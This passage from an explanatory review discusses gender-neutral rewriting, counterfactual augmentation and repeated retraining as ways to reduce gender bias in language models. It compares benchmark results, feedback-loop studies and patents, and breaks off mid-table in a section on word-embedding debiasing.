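The last step in the loop of detection, replacement and retraining is fine-tuning the model on the corrected text. Researchers have tested this step separately by making ordinary text gender-neutral, fine-tuning an existing model on it, and measuring the model's bias before and after. The fine-tuned models usually score better on one bias benchmark but often score worse on another, and they may lose other abilities.

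### Neutralising compared with balancing

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) balances gendered words, making "she" and "he" equally common after "nurse", whereas neutral rewriting replaces both with "they". A model trained on the neutralised text learns to write "they" but learns nothing new about choosing between "she" and "he", so any gendered pronouns it still writes may follow its old preference.

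Bartl and Leavy neutralised their corpus using a catalogue that pairs gendered words with neutral replacements. To compile it, they used a program to search their web-text sample for words that begin or end with a gender marker such as "man" or "girl", then discarded false matches like "ramen" and "Zimmerman". This left 663 singular nouns, of which 417 had a dictionary entry and about 350 passed a final manual check. Only about a fifth of the gender markers in these words were feminine. With plurals added, the catalogue has 692 pairs, compared with 91 in the list used by the NeuTral Rewriter.

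The catalogue gives each word exactly one replacement. Many are unproblematic, such as "hunter" for "huntsman" and "crew member" for "crewman". Others change the meaning, such as "cannibal" for "man-eater" and "childish" for "boyish". The catalogue also replaces "girlfriend" and "boyfriend" with "partner". Both words are common in the sample, with 7,442 and 5,333 uses respectively, compared with 4,551 for "congressman". Replacing them in a news story about a particular couple would be over-neutralisation.

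Bartl and Leavy used the catalogue and the NeuTral Rewriter's list to replace gendered words in web pages, news and Wikipedia articles. The program skipped names but otherwise ignored context. In a second version of the corpus, the NeuTral Rewriter also changed "he" and "she" to "they". One sentence about a man who spoke to "newsmen" now begins "They told reporters", which sounds as if several people spoke. To save computing time, the researchers kept only lines that contained a replacement, about 514,000 tokens, and called the result the Tiny Heap.

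### CrowS-Pairs and HONEST

Bartl and Leavy measured bias with the benchmarks RedditBias, CrowS-Pairs and HONEST. RedditBias compares how well a model predicts Reddit sentences about different groups.

CrowS-Pairs consists of pairs of sentences that differ in only a few words, such as "people who live in trailers are alcoholics" and the same sentence with "mansions" in place of "trailers". Bartl and Leavy used the version from *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021), in which the tester hides the word that differs and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two options. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model favours the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The gender section has 262 pairs.

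*HONEST* (Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy, 2021) measures how often a model completes a sentence with a hurtful word. It combines 28 terms for people, half of them female, with 15 sentence openings to make 420 unfinished sentences, such as "The woman dreams of being a". The model completes each one several times, and a program looks for words from HurtLex, a list of hurtful expressions. With 20 completions per sentence, a score of 14% means that 1,176 of the 8,400 completions contained a listed word. A later version adds terms for LGBTQ+ people.

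Like any word list, HurtLex has gaps. Its Italian part contains "buffone" (clown) but not the feminine "buffona", so it misses some insults to women. It also treats "he is gay" as hurtful, though Nozza and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always so. HONEST cannot detect stereotypes expressed in inoffensive words, such as a claim that women are good at cooking.

### Mixed results for three models

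Bartl and Leavy trained GPT-2, Microsoft's PHI-1.5 and RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that fills in missing words and is not a chatbot. They trained each model for one or three epochs (passes through the corpus). In the table, "nouns" means text with only the catalogue and list replacements, and "nouns and pronouns" means text that also used "they" for "he" and "she". For RedditBias, the table gives the t-value for gender, and negative values indicate stereotyping.

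| Model and training | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | RedditBias (ideal 0) | HONEST, men and women | HONEST, LGBTQ+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original | 56.87 | -1.28 | 14.0% | 14.6% |
| Nouns, 1 epoch | 54.96 | -2.01 | 10.1% | 11.2% |
| Nouns and pronouns, 1 epoch | 54.96 | -0.77 | 10.7% | 11.9% |
| Nouns, 3 epochs | 54.58 | -1.54 | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| Nouns and pronouns, 3 epochs | 54.20 | -1.54 | 12.4% | 12.6% |
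| PHI-1.5, original | 55.73 | -1.83 | 7.9% | 14.2% |
| Nouns, 1 epoch | 51.15 | -2.06 | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| Nouns and pronouns, 1 epoch | 50.76 | -2.26 | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| Nouns, 3 epochs | 51.91 | -2.72 | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Nouns and pronouns, 3 epochs | 51.91 | -2.71 | 9.3% | 12.9% |
| RoBERTa, original | 60.15 | -0.50 | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| Nouns, 1 epoch | 50.19 | -0.56 | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| Nouns and pronouns, 1 epoch | 56.32 | -2.62 | 4.0% | 5.4% |
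| Nouns, 3 epochs | 52.87 | -1.61 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Nouns and pronouns, 3 epochs | 49.04 | 0.22 | 2.8% | 4.1% |

All twelve trained versions scored closer to 50 on CrowS-Pairs than the originals did. RoBERTa improved most, from 60.15 to 49.04. On RedditBias, however, the scores of ten of the twelve versions became more negative. None of the original models had a statistically significant gender bias on this test, but six of the trained versions did, including all four versions of PHI-1.5. HONEST scores for men and women improved in six versions and got worse in the other six.

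Bartl and Leavy report an overall reduction in stereotyping, but acknowledge that results differ across benchmarks and that fine-tuning worked poorly on PHI-1.5. Their table supports a weaker conclusion, since the improvement is consistent on only one benchmark. Rewriting pronouns as well as nouns had no reliable benefit. For RoBERTa, it made the CrowS-Pairs score worse after one epoch and better after three.

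Some of these changes are also small. GPT-2's best CrowS-Pairs score differs from its original score by only seven sentence pairs, while RoBERTa's improved by about 29. A model that chose at random would score between about 44 and 56 in 95% of tests with 262 pairs, and PHI-1.5 already scored in that range before training.

Bartl and Leavy also did not train a model on the same lines before neutralising them, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of neutral wording. Nearly half of the Tiny Heap is news, which is more polite than much of the web, so further training on it might reduce hurtful completions even without the word replacements. They also did not test the models' general abilities, although they warn that replacing words without regard to context may have produced nonsensical sentences.

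### Why bias benchmarks disagree

Many benchmark sentences are faulty. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, checked the gender parts of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, the collection of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences that Lau used. One CrowS-Pairs item compares "women" with "house burglars" as people likely to have committed murder, which reveals little about gender stereotypes. A StereoSet item contrasts a young grandfather with an old one, so it concerns age. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), the paper that introduced that collection, had people check samples of both, and 80% of the CrowS-Pairs examples passed, compared with 62% of StereoSet's. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that CrowS-Pairs centres on American stereotypes, and that its short, isolated sentences cannot reveal bias that depends on a longer text.

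Zakizadeh and Pilehvar then ran both benchmarks on BERT, RoBERTa and similar models, including several that other researchers had already debiased. If both benchmarks measured the same thing, they would rank the models similarly. The rank correlation was 0.325 (1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation), which could easily be due to chance. Correcting or removing faulty sentences raised the correlation to 0.447.

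Differences in content explain more of the disagreement between StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. StereoSet's gender sentences are mostly about personality, such as "He's a brute", while those in CrowS-Pairs are mostly about behaviour, such as whose duty it is to wash the dishes. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also balanced the types of stereotype in the two collections, the correlation rose to 0.667. Training could therefore weaken one kind of stereotype without affecting the other, and a developer who used only one benchmark would not notice.

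A CrowS-Pairs score of 50 does not guarantee fairness. A model with no real preference in any pair would score 50, but so would one that strongly favours the stereotype in half of the pairs and its opposite in the other half.

### How the trained GPT-2 uses "they" and "men"

A more direct test is to check which words a model is most likely to produce after a neutral noun. In *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) adapted an experiment that other researchers had run with French readers. In it, one sentence introduces a group, for example "The athletes were waiting on the steps", and the next mentions that some of the "men", "women" or "people" were in a good mood. The researchers compared the probabilities of these three words after masculine, feminine and neutral nouns. In a singular version, they compared "he", "she" and "they".

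Bartl and colleagues tested GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it for three epochs on text with gender-neutral nouns and pronouns. The fine-tuned model strongly favoured singular "they", even after words that specify a gender, such as "sportsman" or "sportswoman". In a chatbot, this would be over-neutralisation, and it could misgender a user who had asked for "she". They suggest replacing fewer pronouns in the training text.

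In the plural, the fine-tuned GPT-2 gave "men" the highest probability after neutral nouns such as "athletes". The training was supposed to make "people" more likely and bring the probabilities of "men" and "women" closer together. It may have failed because the catalogue consists of compounds such as "sportsman", from which a model may learn little about the plain noun "men". A count of gendered pronouns would therefore have made the training look very successful even though the model still associated neutral nouns with men.

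Larger models without this training also show a masculine bias. After neutral plural nouns, Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the experiment, gave "people" the highest probability, but "men" was about three times as probable as "women". After a neutral singular noun, "he" was more than eight times as probable as "they". (Bartl and colleagues give a ratio of 0.12 for "they" to "he" and describe it as an 88% difference.) Three sizes of OLMo, from 1 to 13 billion parameters, showed similar patterns.

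Masculine bias was less visible when the models wrote their own continuations. Three people labelled 630 English continuations, and 396 of them referred back to the people in the first sentence. In nearly all of the 396, the gender matched that of the original noun, and neutral nouns mostly led to neutral wording. The stronger bias in the probability test may not always affect a chatbot's replies, since a model can often avoid choosing between "men" and "women".

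The researchers tested a German model with 7 billion parameters on masculine nouns, feminine nouns and six inclusive forms, such as "Akademiker:innen" for academics of any gender. "Männer" (men) was always the most probable continuation, even after the feminine "Akademikerinnen". The inclusive forms did make "Frauen" (women) and "Personen" (persons) more probable than the masculine form did. In a small pilot with 160 continuations, the model mostly kept the form it was given, often by repeating the whole phrase. Inclusive wording in a prompt can therefore encourage inclusive replies, but it does not remove the bias towards "Männer".

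### Training on ten to a hundred examples

If a few corrected texts were enough, people could check every one by hand. Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, tested this on BERT with 10, 50 or 100 training examples. They hid the gendered words in each text, compared BERT's confidence in the male and female options, and chose the texts with the largest differences. They then replaced the gendered words in one of three ways:

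- with "person" every time,
- with a matching neutral word, such as "they" or "schoolkid",
- with a phrase that names both genders, such as "he or she".

The table shows results for examples from Wikipedia. The ideal score is 50 on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. "Sensible words" is the percentage of cases in which BERT ranked a meaningful word above a meaningless one.

| Training | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs | Sensible words |
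|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 57.3 | 84.2% |
| Neutral words, 10 examples | 60.3 | 55.5 | 84.0% |
| Neutral words, 100 examples | 60.8 | 56.5 | 83.6% |
| "He or she", 10 examples | 59.4 | 54.6 | 80.3% |
| "He or she", 100 examples | 58.0 | 54.5 | 78.7% |
| CDA, 100 examples | 60.0 | 56.1 | 83.5% |

Fine-tuning BERT on neutral words hardly changed its StereoSet score. Using phrases that name both genders lowered the score slightly but made BERT noticeably worse at choosing sensible words, probably because such phrases produce awkward sentences like "Either he or she needs a gynaecologist". These phrases also balance mentions of men and women rather than removing gender, so the results from using them are weak evidence for neutral wording.

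The results of Thakur and colleagues varied too much between runs to establish their conclusion that ten examples significantly reduce bias. With ten Wikipedia examples and the "he or she" method, the standard deviation of the CrowS-Pairs score was 3.1 points over three runs, which is larger than the average improvement. Some of their successful outputs also just reverse the gender. The original BERT filled in "she" for someone caring and kind but bad at their job, and the trained version filled in "he".

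Replacing every gendered word with "person" produced the best CrowS-Pairs score, 50.6, when the researchers used 100 examples from StereoSet. The model's perplexity was 1.0, the lowest possible value, so it had apparently learned to predict "person" with complete certainty. Its StereoSet score was still 59.5. A model can therefore get a nearly perfect result on one benchmark by learning to give a single answer.

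### Forgetting during further training

Training on a narrow set of texts can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it learned earlier. Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021) measured this in RoBERTa in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*. Their training data consists of Wikipedia sentences about professions and gender-swapped copies of those sentences, so it is a balanced corpus made by counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), although they call it "gender-neutral". The experiment is still relevant here because any further training on a narrow corpus carries the same risk.

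A method called GEEP gives each of 303 professions a new embedding and trains only these embeddings. Experiments compared it with ordinary training, which updates every parameter. They also included models trained on the same Wikipedia sentences without any swaps, a kind of comparison that Bartl and Leavy's experiment lacked.

The table gives scores on GLUE, a set of language tests. The average covers eight tests, including one on judging whether a sentence is grammatical and another on whether one statement follows from another.

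| Training of RoBERTa | GLUE average | Grammar | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 64.1 | 78.4 |
| All parameters, swapped copies added | 80.2 | 38.9 | 60.2 |
| All parameters, no swaps | 81.4 | 40.2 | 66.4 |
| GEEP, swapped copies added | 83.3 | 50.5 | 68.7 |
| GEEP, no swaps | 85.1 | 59.6 | 73.1 |

Ordinary training with swapped copies lowered the average by 6.3 points. Training without swaps lowered it by 5.1, so about four fifths of the drop came from the narrow choice of text and the rest from the swapping. GEEP halved the drop. It also reduced bias more than ordinary training did on Winogender, a test in which a model must work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy rose from 50.9% to 57.3% with ordinary training and to 64.5% with GEEP.

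The damage depends on how much training a model receives and how unfamiliar the text is. When Fatemi and colleagues trained BERT for a tenth as many steps on text that resembled its original training data, the average fell only from 82.0 to 81.3. Their main experiment with RoBERTa used up to 3.3 billion tokens, roughly 2,000 times as many as Bartl and Leavy's longest runs, so fine-tuning on the Tiny Heap may have caused much less forgetting. In Wróblewska and Żuk's Polish experiment, fine-tuning on inclusive text lowered general accuracy by less than one point.

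### Detoxification and minority dialects

An average score can hide damage that mainly affects some users. This is well documented for detoxification, which makes a model less likely to write insults and threats. One common method is to fine-tune the model on non-toxic text to make it forget toxic language.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied this method and three others to GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for the model to predict, on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, equivalent tweets in African American English, and tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Detoxification raised perplexity on all three groups, but most on the last two. One method that steers the model while it writes raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned tweets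 and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English, and strong detoxification with another method increased this ratio to almost 400.

Crowdworkers also noticed the difference when they compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 tweet openings in each dialect with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods made the text less toxic, but quality was consistently lower for African American English. The detoxified models were especially likely to change the subject.

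This happened because of the labels that defined toxic text. Annotators unfamiliar with African American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many genuinely toxic comments mention the minorities they attack. A collection of "non-toxic" comments therefore contains too little of the dialect and too few harmless mentions of these groups, so fine-tuning on it makes a model less likely to produce either, as well as less likely to produce insults.

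Neutral rewriting avoids part of this problem because it keeps the text and changes only some words. But a developer who first used a detector to discard biased texts would recreate it, because detectors wrongly flag many texts by and about minorities. Neutralising can also remove too many references to a group. The fine-tuned GPT-2 prefers "they" after "sportswoman", which suggests that a model can become worse at following a text about a woman, although nobody has measured this model's perplexity on such texts.

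### Fine-tuning larger models

Fine-tuning can also raise or lower the bias scores of larger models. Several recent experiments use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. *PRIDE* (2025) applied LoRA to Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B and measured bias against gender-identity terms such as "gender-fluid". After one epoch, average bias scores fell by nearly 40 points from starting values of 70 to 83. In Mistral, the share of neutral outputs rose from almost zero to 33%.

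The same method can succeed with one model and fail with another. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns cultural rather than gender bias, LoRA reduced bias in Bielik-11B by an average of 16.8% for the groups it targeted. In Qwen3-4B, average bias rose by 13.9%, although this increase could be due to chance. *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods* (2026) reports a clearer failure in models that process speech. Of the many versions saved during training, 86.3% for Qwen3-Omni and 83.8% for Nemotron-3-Omni scored worse on gender bias than the original model.

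The choice of training text also matters. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) tested several methods on Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B and found that fine-tuning methods such as CDA can work well on one dataset or type of bias but poorly on others.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of neutral wording, and the largest models that Bartl and Leavy trained have only 1.5 billion parameters. An experiment with balanced text offers the most suitable design for isolating that effect. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) added gender-swapped sentences to a small corpus before pre-training, which made the corpus about 59% larger. It also trained a comparison model on the original corpus plus duplicates of the same number of randomly chosen sentences. Both models initially learned some aspects of language more slowly, but bias fell clearly only with the swapped sentences.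 A similar comparison for neutral text would need three copies of a model, one trained on the original sentences, one on balanced versions and one on neutralised versions.

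## Retraining a model on its own corrected replies

In the fine-tuning experiments, a program neutralised existing text once, and researchers trained a model on the result. In the full loop, a developer repeatedly trains the chatbot on its own corrected replies. This provides plenty of training text on the topics users ask about. But any bias the detector misses also goes back into the model, and repeated training can reinforce it.

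### Company designs

IBM and Verint have patented systems that search chatbot data for bias and then change the data or the model. Rao, Tan and colleagues (2021) describe an IBM system that analyzes logged conversations in *Bias Detection in Conversational Agent Platforms*. The US patent office granted the patent in March 2022 under the title *Unintended Bias Detection in Conversational Agent Platforms with Machine Learning Model*.

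The system searches users' messages for words about gender, race, religion, sexual orientation or occupation. It replaces each one with another word of the same type, such as "lawyer" with "nurse", and runs both versions of the message through the chatbot's model. In the main example, a customer writes "My daughter works as a bartender and needs a credit card". The system gives "daughter" an importance score of 0.15 and "son" a score of 0.10, so the choice of word affects the model.

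If swaps often change the intent (the type of request the chatbot recognises), the system recommends that people label the affected messages as new training examples, or that the developer adjust the weight of the group words and retrain the model. The system also compares satisfaction ratings for conversations with and without these words.

This is a swap test followed by retraining. It checks only how the chatbot interprets users, so it would miss a reply that calls an unnamed nurse "she". A later IBM patent, *Natural language bias detection in conversational system environments* (Sivakumar, Altaf and colleagues, 2024), also concerns intents. When biased training questions lead a model to favour one intent, the method corrects either those questions or the user's own question.

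In an airline example from Verint's patent *System to detect and reduce understanding bias in intelligent virtual assistants* (Beaver, 2022), every training message about elderly travellers also asks for help with boarding. A model trained on these messages would label anyone who writes "I need help getting onboard" as elderly. The patented system counts how often each pair of labels occurs together and flags pairs above a threshold, such as 80%. A person then adds or removes training messages, or leaves the pattern alone if it is accurate.

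The human check is useful because a program cannot determine from the training data whether a pattern is a prejudice or a fact. But Beaver expects the resulting models to contain no "latent bias", which is too optimistic because the system counts labels and would miss a stereotype in the wording of a message.

These patents describe designs and report no measured benefit. Rao and colleagues mention that 27.4% of messages might change intent after a swap, but this figure is an example of what the system could display, not a test result.

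### The full loop

Wang and Singh (2023), in *Adding Guardrails to Advanced Chatbots*, propose replacing gendered words in a reply before the user sees it. They also warn that biased replies spread their bias when someone uses them to train another model. They did not test the proposal. A loop that corrects replies and then trains on them has seven steps:

1. The developer collects replies together with the conversations that led to them.
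2. A detector flags replies that seem to contain biased wording.
3. A rewriter corrects the flagged replies.
4. A filter discards corrections that are unnecessary or ungrammatical, change the meaning or still contain the bias. People can check the doubtful cases.
5. The developer mixes the corrected replies with other data, such as unflagged replies and text by people. Without this, nearly every training example about a person might contain "they", and the model could forget other abilities.
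6. The developer fine-tunes the model on the mixture, starting either from the latest version or from the original one.
7. The developer measures bias in new replies, preferably with people or a different detector, and starts again.

### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tested a similar procedure to reduce harmful replies in general. In the first stage, a model criticises and revises its own replies, and the researchers then train a model on the revisions.

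The researchers started with a model trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then told it to identify anything harmful, racist, sexist or illegal in this reply, and the model wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. When they told it to rewrite the reply, it advised the user against hacking. The model revised its reply to each prompt four times, each time following a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.

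This produced about 731,000 revised replies from 182,831 prompts. To preserve helpfulness, the researchers mixed in about 271,000 ordinary replies to a separate set of requests, so revisions made up roughly 73% of the mixture. They fine-tuned a pre-trained model on this mixture, rather than the model that had written the replies.

Crowdworkers judged the new model less harmful but also less helpful than the helpful model that had supplied the replies. It was still more harmful than a model trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harm. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Later revisions raised the automatic harmlessness score further, while the helpfulness score fell.

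The model's criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. For large models, leaving out the criticism made almost no difference. A model may therefore be able to fix a problem without explaining it correctly. When a model rewrites text in neutral wording, though, an exaggerated criticism could lead it to change a correct pronoun.

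These results show that a model can learn from revised replies, but they reveal little about biased wording. The instructions mention racism and sexism, but the crowdworkers' ratings combine all kinds of harm, so the improvement could come mostly from requests about hacking or weapons. The prompts were also deliberately provocative, whereas a needless "she" tends to appear in an ordinary answer about a clinic appointment. The researchers trained on the revisions only once, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer repeats the process.

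*BiasFreeBench* tested self-revision on bias more directly. Prompting models to check and redo their replies reduced bias, but the researchers did not train the models on the revised replies.

In the second stage of Constitutional AI, a model picks the less harmful of two replies, and training rewards the chatbot for replies like the ones picked. With too much of this training, the chatbot began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for." Rewarding neutral wording could also produce stock phrases, like the "People of all gender identities" that opened every output of one rewriter.

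### An illustrative model of repeated retraining

A simple calculation shows how the loop can reduce one kind of bias while increasing another. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a description of a real chatbot:

biased share next round = a × [(1 − m) × b₀ + m × (1 − r) × b]

Here b is the share of the chatbot's replies that are currently biased, and r is the detector's recall. After correction, these replies make up a share m of the training mixture, and b₀ is the biased share of the rest. The amplification a is the factor by which the model increases the biased share of its training data. With a = 1.1, a model trained on text that is 10% biased produces replies that are 11% biased.

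Suppose b₀ is 10% and corrected replies make up half of the mixture. Before the loop starts, 11% of the model's replies are biased. A detector with 80% recall misses a fifth of these, so 2.2% of the corrected replies are still biased. On average, 6.1% of the mixture is then biased, which the model amplifies to 6.7%.

If the detector recognises none of the bias, the chatbot's replies go back into training with their full 11% bias. The training mixture then contains 10.5% bias, which the model amplifies to about 11.6%.

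| Round | Detector finds 80% of the bias | Detector finds none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 11.6% |
| 2 | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| 3 | 6.2% | 12.0% |
| Final level | 6.2% | 12.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes in the first two rounds. After that, the other training data adds as much bias as the loop removes. Even a perfect detector would leave bias at 5.5%, so a developer who wants to go lower also has to clean that data or use less of it.

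Using less of it has a price. The final level is a(1 − m)b₀ / [1 − am(1 − r)], which gives these results for different mixtures:

| Corrected replies in the mixture | Detector finds 80% of the bias | Detector finds none of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 50% | 6.2% | 12.2% |
| 80% | 2.7% | 18.3% |

A larger share of corrected replies reduces the bias the detector detects but increases the bias it misses. In this calculation, the undetected bias would never reach a stable level if the share were above about 91%.

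A word list, for example, can find "she" but not a tendency to give women more cautious career advice. If 11% of a chatbot's replies started with each problem, and no reply had both, the loop with equal parts would reduce the total from 22% to 18.4%, a drop of about 16%. Measured by the word list alone, bias would fall by 44%.

The calculation leaves out false alarms and faulty rewrites, and it assumes that amplification is the same in every round and for both kinds of bias. Training on neutral wording could also slightly reduce the stereotyped advice, if the two problems are connected.

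### What happens without correction

Experiments on models trained on their own output can test the part of the calculation about undetected bias. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) proved that feedback doesn't always make bias grow without limit. If people keep supplying some of the new training data, and a model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, the total change is at most δ divided by the share of new data that comes from people. With δ at one percentage point and half of the new data from people, the limit is two points. In the illustration, that would mean at most 12%, close to the 12.2% in the table.

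The size of δ depends partly on how a model chooses its output. Taori and Hashimoto imagine pictures of women who could be either nurses or doctors, in a dataset that labels two thirds of them nurses. A model that always picks the more likely label will call all of them nurses, while one that picks at random in proportion to the labels will keep the share at two thirds.

The next test of feedback used real images. In activities such as cooking, people had labelled about 70% of the images as showing women. The first model already raised this share to 90%, so δ was large and the theory gave no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when models had labelled four fifths of the new images and 95% when they had labelled half. In activities with more men than women, the share labelled as men also rose. In another test, where the first model barely exaggerated the share of dogs in its data,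 that share rose by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds.

Their language experiment showed less amplification. They trained GPT-2 for 13 rounds, in which the model itself wrote 80% of the new sentence completions. When the model chose words with some randomness, 14.5% of the completions were toxic both at the start and at the end. When it searched for the most probable text instead, toxicity fell to 11.5%, but the number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per text. Most chatbots choose words with some randomness, which should limit amplification. But toxicity is different from gender bias, and the experiment did not measure pronouns.

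Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied gender more directly. They first trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 real biographies from 28 professions, and then for five rounds on biographies it had written. In some runs, the model continued the openings of real biographies, writing about half of each text. In others, it read three real biographies as examples and wrote a new one. In each round, they either continued training the latest model or restarted from the same initial model.

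To measure bias, they gave each model real biographies and asked it to choose between two professions, such as nurse and physician. The gender gap in the table summarises how much the model's accuracy differed between men and women in the same profession. Before the first round, the gap was 13.18, and the model correctly answered 42.1% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test.

| Training text | Model trained each round | Gap, round 1 | Gap, round 3 | Gap, round 5 | MMLU, round 5 |
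|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued openings | Latest | 15.84 | 15.90 | 19.38 | 32.1% |
| Continued openings | Starting model | 17.51 | 14.15 | 17.92 | 39.1% |
| New biographies | Latest | 16.36 | 15.64 | 13.45 | 24.6% |
| New biographies | Starting model | 16.39 | 18.15 | 18.90 | 37.3% |

The gap widened in the first round in all four versions, and in three of them it was still well above its original level after five rounds. In the fourth, it returned almost to its original level, but by then the model did no better on MMLU than random guessing among four options. The gap may have narrowed because the model had deteriorated rather than because it had become fairer.

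Training the latest model on continued openings exaggerated existing patterns. The model became relatively better at recognising women as nurses and men as professors. Perplexity fell from 16.07 to 10.55, but Proskurina and colleagues measured it on each round's training text, so the drop mainly means that the model's own writing was easy to predict. A developer who watched only perplexity would have taken the drop as a sign of improvement.

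The same version had mixed results on other measures. Its score on the SoFA bias benchmark doubled from 0.509 to 1.020, while its percentage of stereotyped choices on CrowS-Pairs improved slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%. Proskurina and colleagues describe a consistent rise in bias, which is true of the first round but too strong for the later ones.

Going back to the starting model preserved general ability better in both comparisons, though the gap still widened. It is still the safer choice for repeated retraining, and is similar to what Bai and colleagues did.

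### Filtering and rebalancing the output

Some experiments add a step that resembles correction. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025), Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, 50 instructions such as "Describe the responsibilities of a nurse". The model wrote five new instructions from each, then repeated the process on the new instructions until the third generation had 6,250. The researchers did not retrain the model, so the experiment only shows what happens when a model's output repeatedly becomes its input.

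Kattamuri and colleagues compared the embedding of each instruction with typical male and female examples, and counted the instruction as biased if it was much closer to one than to the other. When 8.0% of instructions were biased at the start, the share rose to 10.9%. When the share started at 18.0%, it fell to 13.4%, and when it started at 27.3%, it fell to 20.3%. They conclude that bias moves towards a level set by the model, between 11% and 13%.

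This resembles the final level in the illustration, where the starting point doesn't matter in the long run. But three generations are too few to establish this, since the highest line was still at 20.3%. A count of stereotyped pairs of pronouns and occupations instead rose from 20.0% to 34.2% in the set with the least initial bias and stayed near 54% in the set with the most.

The researchers also tried two corrections. One filtered out instructions that scored high on the word count, and the other added gender-swapped versions, such as "male nurse". They then trained a classifier to predict whether an instruction was associated with men or women, and used the difference between the two predicted probabilities as their bias score.

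| Initial bias | No correction | Word filter | Swapped versions added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.424 | 0.241 | 0.005 |
| Medium | 0.140 | 0.278 | 0.009 |
| High | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.039 |

The filter helped in one case, doubled the bias in another and had no effect in the third. It may have removed useful variety along with the stereotypes. Adding swapped versions worked much better. Adding neutral instructions instead did not help, and the average score was 0.219, compared with 0.207 for no correction.

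This is some evidence that balancing works better than neutral text, but the score favours balancing because equal numbers of male and female versions push the two probabilities together almost by design. The uncorrected text also scored lowest where the initial bias was highest, which is odd for a measure of bias.

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, tested rebalancing over many more generations, but with image models. Some models trained on labels the previous model had assigned, and others on images it had generated. Accuracy and fairness declined, and on one set of celebrity portraits the smaller gender group eventually disappeared from the generated images. Replacing half of the model-made data with real data slowed the decline considerably.

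To rebalance the data, a program drew somewhat more examples than it needed and tried to select equal numbers from each group. When models learned from earlier models' labels, this improved fairness on three of four datasets. It failed on the fourth, a set of faces labelled by race, because the image generator produced too few non-white faces. A filter can only choose from what a model produces, so if a chatbot rarely describes a female carpenter, a developer will have to get such examples from a rewriter or from people.

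Wyllie and colleagues also show that the choice of evaluation data can hide a retraining loop's failure. When they compared each model with the labels from the model before it, accuracy was nearly 100% and fairness looked almost perfect. The decline appeared only when they compared the models with the original data. A developer could miss a similar decline by testing a retrained chatbot with the same detector that chose its training examples.

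## Audits of the bias that remains when the words are neutral

A rewriter can change "she" to "they" in a chatbot's career advice without changing the advice itself. The strongest objection to word-level repair is that it hides bias from the people looking for it while leaving the model's associations and decisions as they were. Several audits have found bias in replies that contain no biased words, but most did not test a repair, so they do not show whether word replacement could reduce that bias.

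### The origin of the objection

The objection goes back to research on word embeddings, the numbers that represent words. Words with similar uses have similar numbers, so researchers can draw a line from "he" to "she" and measure where any other word falls on it. "Nurse", for example, falls towards "she". Early debiasing methods defined gender bias as a word's position on this line. One method, hard debiasing, set that position to zero for every word that is not gendered by definition. Another, GN-GloVe, trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in a single number, which a developer could then drop.

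Such methods can miss bias that remains in the similarities between words. In a simplified example, three numbers represent each word, and the first is its position between "he" (negative) and "she" (positive). "Nurse" is (0.5, 0.8, 0.1), "receptionist" is (0.4, 0.7, 0.2) and "captain" is (-0.5, 0.1, 0.8). Setting the first number to zero removes the direct link to "she", but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain".

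In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) checked whether this happens in real embeddings. They took the 1,000 words that had originally leaned most strongly towards either gender and used a program to sort them into two groups by similarity alone. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 gender-leaning words and used it to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. The table shows how often each result matched the original leaning. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

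| Test | Before hard debiasing | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
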